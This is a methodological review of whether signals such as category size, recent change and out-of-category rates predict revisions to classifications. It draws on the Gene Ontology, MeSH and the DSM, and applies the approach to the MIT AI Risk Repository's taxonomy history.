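Pesquita and Couto used 15 versions of the Gene Ontology, about six months apart, from January 2005 to January 2012, when it grew from 17,000 to 36,000 terms. For each term they computed 14 features, including its height in the hierarchy, the number of terms beneath it, the number of gene products that biologists had assigned to it (its annotations), and the number of articles in the medical database PubMed that mentioned it.

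In an earlier study, they tried three hand-written rules. One flagged terms with fewer subclasses than their siblings, and the other two flagged terms with more annotations than their siblings, counting either all annotations or only those made by human curators. These gap signals follow sensible, common advice that a thin part of a hierarchy is probably incomplete and that a crowded category needs splitting, but they predicted very poorly. The first rule may even have been backwards, since the later study found that terms with many descendants tended to grow.

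The learned models had an F-measure between 0.10 and 0.27, depending on the set of terms, when predicting which exact terms would gain a new child. The F-measure rose to between 0.49 and 0.86 when a new term anywhere in the branch counted. Both ranges come from models whose only input was the number of terms beneath each term, so they do not show how well a model using all 14 features would identify the exact term.

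Part of the difference is arithmetic. A branch grows whenever any term in it gains a child, so positive cases are more common among branches, and that raises the F-measure even for a model with no skill. The 0.86 belongs to a set of about 65 very broad terms. If three quarters of them grew in a given interval, somebody who flagged all 65 would do equally well:

F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 1 ÷ (0.75 + 1) = 0.86

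Terms four levels below the root allow a fairer comparison. In the part of the ontology that covers biological processes, 29% of these terms had a branch that grew in a typical six-month interval. Flagging every term would therefore give an F-measure of 0.45, and the model reached 0.71. The study's headline result, 0.79, comes from a different set of biological processes and a one-year interval. More branches grow in a year than in six months, so comparing 0.79 with 0.45 would overstate the model's advantage.

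The share that grows in a year can be at most double the six-month share, which puts a ceiling on what flagging everything could achieve:

| Part of the Gene Ontology | Branches that grew in six months | F from flagging all, six months | Highest possible F from flagging all, one year | F from branch size alone, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological process | 29% | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Cellular component | 12% | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
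| Molecular function | 8% | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.67 |

For biological processes, flagging everything would reach the ceiling of 0.74 only if no branch grew in both halves of the year. Large branches probably grow repeatedly, so the true baseline should be well below that. Molecular functions provide the clearest evidence of skill, even though their F-measure is the lowest of the three, because flagging everything would score so poorly there.

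### Size, recent growth and outside attention

Adding features to branch size improved the score only sometimes. For biological processes four levels down, size alone scored 0.74 and the best combination of features scored 0.76. On a second set of about 1,190 biological processes, size alone scored 0.70 and all the features together scored 0.78. For molecular functions, none of the combinations that Pesquita and Couto tried with the same simple algorithm beat size alone.

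Mentions in PubMed did worse than size, scoring 0.60 on the first set of biological processes and 0.66 on the second. Of the study's features, this one comes closest to an outside sign of demand for new concepts. But it counts articles about terms already in the ontology, so it would miss a topic that biologists discuss under a name the ontology lacks.

Large branches have more places where a new term could go, but this doesn't seem to fully explain their growth. Pesquita and Couto calculated how often branches of each size would grow if every term had the same chance of gaining a child, and the real pattern was significantly different. The number of annotations per descendant, which removes much of the effect of size, also scored fairly well, at 0.69. Pesquita and Couto suggest that size and annotations both reflect scientific interest in an area.

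The Gene Ontology's editors work with a group of annotators to make sure that areas due for intensive annotation have the terms they need. Annotation counts may therefore partly reflect the editors' own plans, which would make them mildly circular as a gap signal.

Pesquita and Couto also tried an older method that looks for design problems in a hierarchy by checking how evenly people use its links. They used annotation counts in place of browsing data. The method had lower precision than their learned model at almost every level of recall. Its measures worked better as inputs to a classifier than as a ranking, which suggests that they were somewhat informative but that the original rule for interpreting them was poor.

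Recent growth was also informative in MeSH. Tsatsaronis and colleagues added features that recorded how much each measurement had changed since the previous year. The three most informative features were the recent changes in a heading's number of siblings, descendants and direct children. Annotations per descendant and the number of PubMed results for the heading's descendants ranked next. The number of results may be informative partly because a heading with more descendants will usually have more results.

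Later work on MeSH also found that the shape of the hierarchy helps predict revisions. *MeSHelper* (Yang, Huang and Liu, 2024) predicted whether a heading would be revised with an F-measure of 0.92, and features of the MeSH tree contributed most. The significance of that score depends on the share of headings that changed. Predicting the type of revision was harder. The F-measure was 0.84 when all headings were weighted equally but 0.72 when all types of revision were weighted equally, so the model was weaker on the rarer types.

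A gap signal should therefore have to beat both category size and the forecast that recently changed categories will change again. Neither baseline requires unmatched cases or inspection of a model's internals.

### How long to wait for a revision

The case of "lipid transporter activity" shows how much a score can depend on the test date. The model predicted that this branch of the Gene Ontology would grow by the January 2010 version. It did not, so the prediction counted as an error. The July 2010 version then added a term two levels below it, and the January 2011 version added another. Pesquita and Couto take this as a sign that their scoring may be too strict.

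It is weak evidence of foresight, though. They chose it as an illustration, and many branches grow eventually without any help from a model. If 29% of branches grow in each half-year, independently of what happened before, about half will grow within a year:

1 − (1 − 0.29)² ≈ 0.50

Late additions therefore count in the model's favour only if they are more common after wrong warnings than after no warning.

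Tsatsaronis and colleagues predicted whether a MeSH heading would gain direct children, using prediction windows of one to six years. They used the 1999 to 2011 releases of the three largest parts of MeSH, which cover organisms, diseases, and chemicals and drugs. The best F-measures were between 0.11 and 0.21 with a one-year window, and between 0.60 and 0.66 with windows of three or four years. In the best result for diseases, 80% of the flagged headings gained children within four years, and these made up 57% of all the headings that did.

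With long windows, the same revision can appear in both the training and test data. Suppose the window is two years and a heading gains a child in 2002. A model trained on the heading's 2000 version would learn from that addition, and a test on the 2001 version would then credit the model for predicting it. Tsatsaronis and colleagues avoided this by leaving a gap. In this example, testing would start with the 2002 release and count only additions from 2003 onwards.

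The gap has a cost. Long windows and long training periods soon use up 13 releases, and the best three-year and four-year scores each come from a single test year. With one year less of training and two test years instead of one, the four-year F-measure was lower in all three parts of MeSH:

| Part of MeSH | Five training years, one test year | Four training years, two test years |
|---|---|---|
| Organisms | 0.59 | 0.42 |
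| Diseases | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Chemicals and drugs | 0.60 | 0.49 |

Tsatsaronis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the additional training data. One unusually easy test year would also produce it, and there is no second test year for comparison.

### Why good scores can vanish at the next release

Meroño-Peñuela and colleagues conducted the broadest study, collecting 139 series of versions. Of these, 134 came from Linked Open Vocabularies, a library of the vocabularies that websites use to describe their data. The rest included eight versions of DBpedia's categories and eight of an occupational classification applied to historical Dutch censuses. A concept counted as changed if its label, defining properties or set of members differed at all between versions. This definition is much broader than the sense of revision used here, since a category could count as changed merely because it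 had gained members.

For DBpedia, F-measure fell from 0.98 on held-back training data to 0.67 on the next version, and ROC area fell from 0.81 to 0.58. One likely reason is that categories change in groups. The category for college coaches, for example, had 23 siblings before it moved to a new parent and 344 afterwards. If some of those siblings are in the training data, a model can learn to recognise the others. This helps little with the next release, in which a different branch may move.

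The results for Linked Open Vocabularies come only from held-back training data, so they are not a backtest. Their average F-measure of 0.92 also seems to contradict their average ROC area of 0.57. The results for Geonames, a place-name vocabulary in the same study, help explain this apparent contradiction. Precision was 0.438, recall 0.662, F-measure 0.527 and ROC area 0.5.

These are exactly the scores of a model that gives every concept the same answer when that answer is right for 66.2% of them. The calculation scores "changed" and "unchanged" separately and then averages the two, weighted by how common each is. The rarer outcome contributes nothing because the model never predicts it:

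precision = 0.662 × 0.662 = 0.438

recall = 0.662 × 1 = 0.662

F = 0.662 × (2 × 0.662 × 1 ÷ 1.662) = 0.527

If 95% of the concepts in a vocabulary have the same outcome, the same model gets an F-measure of 0.93 while its ROC area stays at 0.5. An average of 0.92 is therefore easy to reach in vocabularies where nearly all concepts stay the same or nearly all change.

Rebuilt versions were particularly hard to predict. Scores were poor for the census versions of 1889 and 1930 and for the DBpedia versions of 2010 and 2011. According to historical research cited by Meroño-Peñuela and colleagues, the two census versions were revised almost from scratch. They also held few records per occupation, which made the measurements less reliable. Pesquita and Couto likewise warn that their method is unsuited to the reorganisation of a whole branch. A model trained on routine additions has few or no examples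 of a rebuild to learn from.

Meroño-Peñuela and colleagues found that changes were easier to predict in vocabularies with more past versions, and in those whose releases mostly added statements and left the old ones in place. Their evidence that shorter gaps between releases help is less direct. Gap length appeared in a separate model of which type of algorithm did best, where short gaps favoured most types, but not in their model of prediction quality. Frequent releases might help because the measurements are more recent and each release combines fewer unrelated changes, but the study does not isolate that effect.

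Adding older versions to the training data did not help every algorithm. In one comparison, it lowered the F-measure of a neural network from 0.82 to 0.30 but raised that of naive Bayes, a simpler method, from 0.72 to 0.84. A flexible model can learn patterns from old releases that no longer hold.

### Where new headings come from

A backtest also needs to know where the cases were before their category existed. Nentidis, Krithara and colleagues (2021), in *What is all this new MeSH about?*, traced this for the 6,915 headings that joined MeSH between 2006 and 2020 and were still there in 2020:

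| Before the new heading existed | New headings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Indexers filed the topic under older headings, but MeSH did not list it as a concept | 3,060 | 44% |
| The topic had a supplementary record, mostly for chemicals, linked to older headings | 1,616 | 23% |
| The topic was a listed concept inside an older heading | 519 | 8% |
| No earlier home | 1,720 | 25% |

For three quarters of the new headings, indexers could already file the articles under existing headings. Until 2015, for example, they filed articles on Zika virus infection under "Arbovirus Infections" and "Flavivirus Infections". An out-of-category rate would have missed this gap because every article fitted a category. A signal based on distinct clusters within existing categories would have been more likely to detect it.

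The remaining quarter would not necessarily have produced many unmatched articles. Nentidis and colleagues expect that these topics, such as "Long Term Adverse Effects" (introduced in 2015), rarely appeared in earlier literature. Some new categories may be added before there are enough cases to affect any signal.

The study also shows a weakness in matching each new category only to the branch that receives it. Of the 5,195 new headings whose topics earlier headings had covered, 35% ended up neither above nor below at least one of those earlier headings. For example, indexers had filed articles about necroptosis, a form of programmed cell death, under "Necrosis". In 2020 necroptosis got its own heading under "Regulated Cell Death", while "Necrosis" stayed only among the diseases. A signal that rose among the necrosis articles would have correctly indicated the gap, but a rule that checked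 only the receiving branch would have counted it as an error. A fairer rule would also accept a signal in the category that previously held the cases.

Backtesting is possible with MeSH because many new headings include a note on where indexers previously filed the topic. Maintainers of an AI taxonomy could do the same with little effort by recording which old categories the first cases in each new category came from.

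The timing of new headings often depended on the library's own projects. The library added more than 900 in 2006, when it was restructuring its chemical headings and encouraging staff to promote supplementary records. In 2017, a project to align MeSH with a standard list of gene families added almost 290. Additions of headings for concepts with no earlier place in MeSH were much steadier, averaging about 115 a year with a standard deviation of 22, compared with an average of 108 and a standard deviation of 131 for promotions of supplementary records.

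A yearly backtest on all new headings would therefore partly test whether a signal could predict the library's work schedule. Restricting the backtest to topics that had no earlier place in the classification would avoid much of this noise but would discard three quarters of the revisions.

Supplementary records are also a list of candidates that already have names, but predicting which will become headings is still hard because few do. MeSH had about 214,000 of these records in 2013, and only 1,616 became lasting headings in 15 years.

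### Residual diagnoses before DSM-5

The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) offers the closest thing to a historical test of the out-of-category rate. DSM-IV, the fourth edition, appeared in 1994, and DSM-5 followed in 2013. In DSM-IV, each broad class of disorders had a "not otherwise specified" diagnosis for patients who were clearly ill but did not meet the criteria for any named disorder. The share of patients in a class who received this diagnosis is an out-of-category rate for that class.

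DSM-IV fully recognised only two eating disorders, anorexia nervosa and bulimia nervosa. Fairburn and Bohn (2005), in *Eating disorder NOS (EDNOS)*, combined four samples of adult outpatients, 675 people in all, and found that 60% had the residual diagnosis, with a range of 50% to 71% across the samples. These patients were about as unwell as those with a named disorder.

Fairburn and Bohn divided the residual group in two. Some patients narrowly missed the criteria for anorexia or bulimia, for instance because their weight was slightly too high. Others combined features of both disorders in a way that matched neither. Fairburn and Bohn believed most patients belonged to the second group, so they expected looser criteria to have only a modest effect. As a short-term solution, they preferred to loosen the criteria and add a new diagnosis, "mixed eating disorder".

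DSM-5 instead loosened the criteria for the two named disorders and made binge eating disorder a separate diagnosis. The signal succeeded here in the sense that a very high out-of-category rate preceded both a redefinition and an addition. But this success is circular because one purpose of the changes was to limit the residual group, as *Clinical characteristics and distinctiveness of DSM-5 eating disorder diagnoses* explains.

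The rate did not reveal the new concept either. Binge eating disorder was already listed by name in the appendix of DSM-IV, according to *An update on the prevalence of eating disorders in the general population*. It also made up only 9% to 17% of the residual group in the three samples for which Fairburn and Bohn give figures.

Caudle, Pang and colleagues (2015), in *A retrospective study of the impact of DSM-5 on the diagnosis*, measured the effect of the revision by applying both editions to the records of 285 patients at a clinic in Melbourne. The residual group shrank from 99 patients (35%) to 32 (11%). Of the 67 who left it, 65 moved to anorexia, two to bulimia and none to binge eating disorder. The most important change was that DSM-5 no longer required a patient's periods to have stopped, a condition that 49 of the 65 had not met.

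The clinic was not typical. Nearly half of its patients already had anorexia under the old rules, compared with about 15% in Fairburn and Bohn's samples, and doctors may have sent people with binge eating disorder elsewhere. Caudle and colleagues also counted some patients of normal weight as having anorexia if they had lost weight rapidly. Other clinicians might have diagnosed these patients with atypical anorexia and left them in the residual group. Even so, the result shows that a large out-of-category rate can come mostly from boundaries that are too narrow. A backtest that counted only new categories would have left out most or all of the reclassification at this clinic when scoring the signal.

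The same signal did not lead to a change in the categories for personality disorders. *The role of identity in the DSM-5 classification of personality disorders* lists six arguments that reformers made for a substantial change. One was that "not otherwise specified" was the personality disorder that clinicians diagnosed most often. Others were that patients frequently met the criteria for several disorders at once, and that there were 256 ways to qualify for borderline personality disorder. In December 2012, the association's board nevertheless decided to keep all ten disorders and their criteria, which the article attributes to political controversy.

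The manual included the proposed replacement in a separate section as an alternative model. *Personality disorder coverage, prevalence, and convergence* (Clark, Ro and colleagues, 2024) describes this model, in which clinicians rate how badly a person's functioning is impaired and identify the person's harmful traits. The model keeps six named disorders and adds a diagnosis, specified by traits, for people who meet the general criteria but fit none of the six. Patients who would once have been "not otherwise specified" get a description of what they have, without a new category for every combination of traits.

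Clark and colleagues also tested whether the alternative model would pick out a different set of patients, a possible worry among clinicians. In 607 people, the two models gave largely the same results for who had any personality disorder, but agreement on specific disorders varied. Adoption has still been slow. In the United States, the official codes for health records and insurance follow the old categories, and the alternative model requires assessments that few clinicians routinely use.

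*Wherefrom and Whither PD?* argues that keeping the old list was probably better than adopting the new model immediately, because neither researchers nor clinicians had fully tested the model and many of them would have found it unfamiliar. A signal can therefore correctly identify a gap even when the available remedy is not ready.

The residual diagnosis remained common in at least some places. In *Personality disorder not otherwise specified heterogeneity and its implication*, Bailo, Vimercati and colleagues (2021) reported that it was the second most common diagnosis among people referred to an Italian therapeutic community, at 26%. They note that it can serve as a catch-all for complicated or unclear cases, which is another reason a high rate may not point to one missing concept.

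Whether the personality disorder signal was a false alarm depends on the classification. The eleventh edition of the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD), which the World Health Organization ratified in 2019, requires only a severity rating for personality disorders and leaves the description of traits optional. The same clinical problem thus led to a complete rebuild in the ICD and no change to the main list in the other manual. The outcomes differed because of the institutions that maintained the lists, and an out-of-category rate does not measure institutional differences.

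Two classes of disorder are too few to establish how well the signal works, and they are a biased sample because they are well known for the trouble their residual groups caused. DSM-IV had similar residual diagnoses for anxiety and mood disorders, as *The severity and status of eating disorder NOS* points out. A proper backtest would collect the rate for every class and score the type or extent of each DSM-5 revision, because almost every class is likely to change in some way over 19 years.

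### What carries over to AI taxonomies

The most useful method to borrow from these studies is the comparison with simple forecasts. Anyone with two releases of an AI taxonomy can record how many cases and subcategories each category has and whether it changed between the two. These figures may predict later revisions well if maintainers of AI taxonomies also concentrate on the areas that attract the most interest.

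The learned models will be harder to reuse because AI taxonomies are small. In the Gene Ontology, about 370 biological process terms were four levels down, and in each half-year roughly 110 of them had a branch that grew. MANDATE, the taxonomy of AI agent failures, has 23 categories, which is far too few examples for a classifier with 14 features. Predicting which branches will grow would not help much either, because MANDATE has only seven groups and a single release with many changes could affect most of them.

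Short release histories also make backtesting difficult. Pesquita and Couto's method needs at least three versions, two for training and a later one for testing. The Gene Ontology had enough releases for them to choose the spacing between versions. MeSH has come out every year for decades, but even there the best results depended on one test year. An AI taxonomy with three or four releases would have almost none left for choosing a threshold or a window.

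The subject matter of AI taxonomies is also less stable. The Gene Ontology mostly grows by adding detail, because what a gene does in a cell stays much the same while biologists learn more about it. AI systems change, and a pattern learned from the failures of chatbots may not hold for agents that run for days. Revisions of AI taxonomies may therefore resemble the rebuilt census versions, which the models predicted badly, more than the steady growth of the Gene Ontology.

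The largest difference is in the predictors. Pesquita and Couto describe four kinds of evidence that a classification needs to change. One of them, a new case that the existing classes cannot describe, is close to the out-of-category rate. In their experiments, however, they represented this evidence by the number of PubMed articles mentioning a term or its children. None of these studies counted unmatched cases, so the weak performance of that feature is little evidence about how well unmatched cases would predict revisions.

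## What the revision records of AI risk and harm taxonomies show

The MIT AI Risk Repository has had four releases since August 2024. In that time its maintainers added one category to their list of AI harms and removed none. A backtest therefore has three intervals between releases and one revision to predict, which is far too little data for a significance test. But the maintainers have documented their methods in some detail, so it is still possible to work out what each gap signal could have detected before the revision.

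*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects the risks named in published frameworks of AI risk and classifies each one under two taxonomies. The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by type of harm, into domains and subdomains. The Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Each case in the repository is a passage from a document and need not describe harm that has occurred.

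### Four releases and one new subdomain

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists the releases, and successive versions of the paper by Slattery and colleagues supply most of the exact counts:

| Release | Frameworks | Risks extracted | Subdomains | Change to the list of subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 777 | 23 | First release |
| December 2024 | 56 | Over 1,000 | 23 | None |
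| April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 | 24 | "Multi-agent risks" added |
| December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 | 24 | None |

As of August 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative listed no later release in the guide to its website.

This history is short but easy to reconstruct incorrectly. The December 2025 announcement mentions about 200 new risk categories and over 1,700 coded risks, but the totals in the paper rise by only 113, and 1,506 of the 1,725 risks are classified in the Domain Taxonomy. A law firm's summary of the April 2025 release, Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, attributes 22 new frameworks to that release, but 13 of them were added in December 2024, so a backtest that relied on the summary would put those 13 in the wrong interval.

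The numbering is also unreliable. In the paper, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud, but the list on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, reverses them. A program that matched categories by number would report two redefinitions that never happened. The definitions had only minor wording changes between August 2024 and April 2025.

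The release dates are also hard to predict. In *Repository Updates* (2024), the MIT AI Risk Initiative planned an update every quarter of 2025 and called adding or removing categories a "stretch goal". It made two releases in 2025, and the first already contained the new category. Releases so far have come four, four and eight months apart, so a six-month prediction window would sometimes contain no release.

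### How unmatched risks produced the first list

Most of the repository's revisions happened before the first release. Slattery and colleagues used best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers sort their cases with an existing framework, look for themes among the cases that don't fit, and change the framework to accommodate them. They repeat this until the framework fits the cases. For the Domain Taxonomy, the team started from a 2022 list of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

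| Stage | Risks sorted | Subcategories afterwards | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting list | None | 20 | |
| First round | 100 | 24 | New area for AI capability and safety; new entries for security attacks, competitive pressure and governance failure |
| Second round | 100 more | 22 | Labels widened beyond language models; two entries absorbed into others |
| Third round | Remaining 577 | 23 | One subcategory split into misaligned behaviour and dangerous capabilities |

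The early rounds added subcategories. The third round covered almost three times as many risks as the first two combined, but it changed the number of subcategories only by splitting one. That subcategory had mixed what an AI system does with what it can do. An out-of-category rate would have missed this problem because the risks fitted the old subcategory well enough.

The team's change log does not quite match its lists. The log dates the addition of AI welfare and rights to the second round, but the first-round list already had an entry called "AI sentience and rights". The log also omits the second round's two apparent mergers. The team moved lethal autonomous weapons from their own entry to an example within the weapons subcategory, and combined misrepresentation with discrimination. Comparing the lists directly is therefore a better way to date revisions, and the log is useful mainly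 for the reasons behind them.

### Why these unmatched cases are not a test

The first round should not count as a success for the out-of-category rate, because the team created the new categories from the risks that did not fit. The new categories therefore appeared in the same areas as those risks. Suppose that 15 of the 100 risks had no place and the coders created three categories to hold them. The unmatched risks would then "predict" all three new categories perfectly, even if the coders had misread all 15.

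The circularity is worse in a best-fit synthesis than when a maintainer revises a list because a signal rose. The signal affects when the maintainer revises, but the maintainer could still decide that the alarm was false or change a different part of the list. In a best-fit synthesis, the unmatched cases also determine what the new category contains, so there is no separate outcome to predict.

The rounds could have supported a weaker test if the team had kept some documents apart. Of the 43 original frameworks, 21 came from database searches, 13 from following citations and nine from expert suggestions. One group could have drafted new categories from the first 21. A second group could have sorted the other 22 using the starting list, without seeing the new categories, and recorded what did not fit. If those items clustered where the first group had added categories, the signal would hold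 for cases that did not produce the revision. This would not be a forecast, because both sets come from the same period. The frameworks found through citations are also hardly independent of those found by searching.

Slattery and colleagues do not give the unmatched share for each of the three rounds. Those figures would show how quickly the share fell as the list improved and make a later rise easier to interpret.

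### What prompted the multi-agent subdomain

The subdomain added in April 2025 covers harms that arise when AI systems interact with one another. The change log stops at the first release, which had 23 subdomains, so readers have to infer why this one was added.

New literature is the most likely trigger for the new subdomain. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, published on 19 February 2025, distinguishes three kinds of failure: miscoordination between agents with the same goals, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion, where agents cooperate in ways people don't want. It also lists seven risk factors, such as private information, network effects and new security vulnerabilities. The repository's description of the subdomain cites the report and lists the same three failures and seven risk factors. Burges Salmon also says the subdomain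 reflects recent research on complex interactions between agents.

Outside suggestions may also have played a part. The maintainers have a public form for proposing documents, and they email the people who wrote the included frameworks to ask for more documents. The foundation's report entered the repository through this consultation, but that doesn't show whether anybody asked for a new category.

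New literature could have prompted the multi-agent subdomain because its risks did not fit the existing ones. Slattery and colleagues write that they repeat the fitting process when they add new frameworks. In April 2025, three documents had risks in the subdomain, all added in that release: the foundation's report, a taxonomy of systemic risks from general-purpose AI, and a catalogue of risk sources meant to support technical standards. The team's published percentages for the subdomain are consistent with a total of 46 risks. Most likely, the team added the literature, found no obvious place for its risks, and created the subdomain, all within a few weeks.

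A small inconsistency suggests that the decision came late. The team's coverage table marks the foundation's report under multi-agent risks but lists its total as zero subdomains. The totals for the other two documents are also one too low, so somebody seems to have added the multi-agent column after calculating the totals.

The number of unmatched risks cannot have been the only consideration, because the subdomain for AI welfare and rights was added with far fewer. Its published percentages in April 2025 are consistent with three risks from two documents, one of them newly added. If the total was three, at most two of the 777 risks in the first release concerned AI welfare, and they would have changed an out-of-category rate by at most about a quarter of a percentage point. The team included the category anyway, reasoning that safety could cover protecting AI systems from humans as well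 as humans from AI systems.

### What the public data could have signalled

The natural freeze date for a backtest is 31 December 2024, when the team announced the last release before the revision. Two of the four signals are unavailable: the residual, because the repository contains only text, and disagreement, because a single author coded each update. According to a later version of the paper, nobody has formally tested whether outsiders can use the categories reliably.

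The team came close to producing a disagreement signal. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the coder flags risks that are unclear or hard to classify and settles them in discussion with the rest of the team. A dated list of those flags, with the categories being considered, would take almost no effort to keep and would show where coders hesitated before the discussion.

For the out-of-category rate, the nearest substitute is the share of extracted risks that have no place in the Domain Taxonomy:

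| Release | Risks without a place | Share |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 71 of 777 | 9.1% |
| April 2025 | 203 of 1,612 | 12.6% |
| December 2025 | 219 of 1,725 | 12.7% |

The December 2024 announcement gives no such count, so the last value before the revision, which matters most, is missing. The rise between August 2024 and April 2025 may reflect a change in what was counted rather than a growing gap in the taxonomy. In the first release, the 71 risks could not be classified because their source gave too little information. By April 2025, the team had also excluded 87 entries from the Causal Taxonomy because they did not meet its definition of a risk. If those 87 are among the 203, only 116 remain, or 7.2%, which is lower than in the first release.

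The coding rules also lower the rate. The Domain Taxonomy has no "other" category, and a risk that touches several subdomains goes into the most relevant one. A passage about trading agents that learn to collude could have gone under competitive dynamics, and one about attacks spreading between agents could have gone under security. Before Zika virus had its own heading, articles on it similarly went under broader headings.

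None of the documents from the first two releases has an entry under multi-agent risks. The documents may not have discussed such risks, in which case a signal computed from the repository had nothing to detect, or the team may not have relabeled the older entries. Since the database includes quotes and page numbers, a researcher could settle this by rereading the entries from 2024. If some contain multi-agent passages, the researcher could then check whether those passages formed a cluster that a program could have found at the time.

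Novelty is the most practical of the four signals, because anyone can compare the text of a new framework with the risks already in the database. The foundation's report would probably have scored high, but the score would have been of little use as a warning. The report probably caused the revision, and the maintainers were already collecting citation counts for the new version of their paper on 26 March 2025, five weeks after the report appeared.

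A search of the wider literature could have given earlier notice. The catalogue of risk sources dates from October 2024. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also describes a 2024 research agenda by Anwar and colleagues that discusses multi-agent safety failures, but it entered the repository only in December 2025. A novelty signal should therefore use the date a document became public.

More notice would have come with more false alarms. One of the frameworks added in December 2024, by Coghlan and Parker, is entirely about how AI could harm animals, including intentionally, accidentally and by missing chances to help them. The team filed its risks under environmental harm, a subdomain whose definition mentions data centres' energy use and the carbon footprint of hardware. Almost any novelty measure would probably have flagged this document. Two releases later, the taxonomy still has no category for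 animals, so a backtest would have to count the flag as a false alarm, even though the taxonomy arguably does have a gap there.

Signals based on real incidents would probably have missed the multi-agent revision entirely. The Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in its announcement that most of the dynamics it described had not yet emerged. Risk taxonomies often include risks that no one has observed yet. Weidinger and colleagues had marked ten of the 20 subcategories in the MIT team's starting list as anticipated but not yet observed. Unlike failure taxonomies, which can grow as failures accumulate, a risk taxonomy may grow because someone has made a good argument about the future.

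Category size would have predicted reasonably well where the list would change. The new subdomain belongs to the largest domain, AI system safety, failures and limitations, which held 26% of all risks in April 2025. Without the multi-agent risks, that domain would have held about 23%, still more than the next largest at 19%.

### A high "other" rate with no revision

The Causal Taxonomy has an "other" option for each of its three questions, and maintainers use it heavily. In April 2025 it accounted for 20% of answers about who or what causes a risk, 31% about intent and 25% about timing. The shares were almost the same in December 2025. The taxonomy has kept the same categories through all four releases.

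The share of "other" answers about timing also varies by type of risk. It is 6% for exposure to toxic content, but 53% for competitive dynamics and 49% for AI systems pursuing their own goals. Such a concentration would help justify adding a category. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that several stages might represent an AI system's life better than a division into before and after deployment. A later version of the paper repeats the point and notes that developers now retrain and update models continuously, but they have not changed the division.

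Part of the reason may be that "other" combines risks that arise both before and after deployment with risks whose source does not give a time. Extra stages would not help with the second group, and might not help much with the first if a risk persists through every stage. The team would need separate counts for "both" and "unclear" to know how much of the 25% a revision could assign to a specific stage.

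An early version of the taxonomy had separate options for "both" and "unclear". In the first round of testing, the coders also distinguished risks with an ambiguous cause from those caused by something other than humans or AI, such as aliens, which one paper had mentioned. In the second round, they concluded that most risks fitted two main options and combined everything else into a single "other". A backtest would record a split and then a merger, though the second change largely reversed the first.

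Those rounds are also the best evidence in the record that annotators' difficulties can lead to revisions. The coders kept confusing "unclear" with "unintentional", so they renamed "unclear". They always used the "environmental" option under intent to mean that nobody was acting, so they moved it to the question about causes. Both redefinitions followed confusion about what the labels meant. But the coders made the changes themselves, and the paper doesn't report how much they agreed beforehand, so there is again nothing to backtest.

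### Other version histories inside the repository

The repository treats different editions of the same framework as separate documents. This is awkward for its statistics, because a statement such as "16% of documents mention this risk" counts some teams two or three times. But it also provides a rough revision history for several lists besides MIT's own, with every edition sorted by the same 24 subdomains. Comparing the entries for three of these lists gives the following changes:

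| List | Editions | Subdomains gained | Subdomains lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's risk taxonomy | 2021 to 2022 | None | None |
| Google DeepMind's risk taxonomy | 2022 to 2023 | Pollution of the information ecosystem; AI pursuing its own goals | None |
| MLCommons' safety benchmark | Version 0.5 (2024) to version 1.0 (2025) | Privacy; overreliance | Disinformation and surveillance; lack of capability |
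| International AI Safety Report | Interim edition (2024) to 2025 edition | Lack of capability | Overreliance |

Four transitions, three of them with changes, would more than double the sample, but the evidence is not good enough to use them as they stand. The coding shows which harms a document covers, and coverage can change without the categories changing. Google DeepMind's 2023 paper was about generative AI, while the earlier ones were about language models, so its two additions may only reflect the wider subject. The privacy entry for MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, may be a mistake, because in a separate table sorted by domain, Slattery and colleagues list version 0.5 as already covering privacy.

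The last two rows also show how much depends on the coder. Overreliance appears in only one of the lists, and lack of capability appears only in the other. Both are broad subdomains, and one person made each coding decision. Before treating any of these differences as a revision, a researcher would have to compare the two editions' own categories and look for a stated reason for the change. For now, the repository provides one usable revision (the multi-agent subdomain) and a list of places to look for more.

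### Forecasts that later releases can settle

Because there is so little revision history to test on, the gaps people can already identify in the current list are more valuable as forecasts. Each can be recorded with a date and its nearest existing category, then checked against the next releases to see whether the maintainers acted on it.

| Possible gap | Where the risk would go now | What would count as confirmation |
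|---|---|---|
| Grief when a company discontinues an AI companion | Overreliance and unsafe use | A new subdomain, or a definition that mentions losing the system |
| Harm to animals | Environmental harm | A new subdomain, or a definition that mentions animals |
| Harm from AI systems with robotic bodies | Lack of capability, or one of the human-computer interaction subdomains | A new subdomain, or a definition that mentions robots |
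| Risks that span several stages of development | "Other" under timing | Additional stages in the Causal Taxonomy |

Grief over losing an AI companion is the hardest example to judge. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, overreliance includes emotional dependence on an AI system and inappropriate relationships with it. A coder would probably file grief there, since people who did not depend on the companion would have less to grieve. But the definition covers harm from using a system, and this harm comes from losing it. The remedies also differ, since reducing attachment would address overreliance, while notice periods or a way to keep the companion might address the grief. A growing cluster within the overreliance subdomain would therefore be a better sign of a gap than the out-of-category rate, and a split or redefinition of the subdomain would be a more likely response than a new entry.

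The maintainers' own paper supports the robot example. Its 74-framework version predicts that new categories will emerge where the current domains meet, and it names the combination of language models and robots as a possible source. The December 2025 release included a framework by Perlo and colleagues devoted entirely to AI systems that act in the physical world. That framework has four categories (informational, economic, social and physical), but the MIT list did not change to accommodate it. December 2025 is therefore a reasonable starting date for the forecast, and one release has already passed without a change to the list.

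The forecasts should be scored against the assumption that the list will not change, which was correct in two of the three intervals so far. The forecast window should close after a set number of releases or on a fixed date, whichever comes first, for instance after the next two releases or at the end of 2028. A window measured only in releases could stay open indefinitely, since at least eight months had passed without a release by August 2026.

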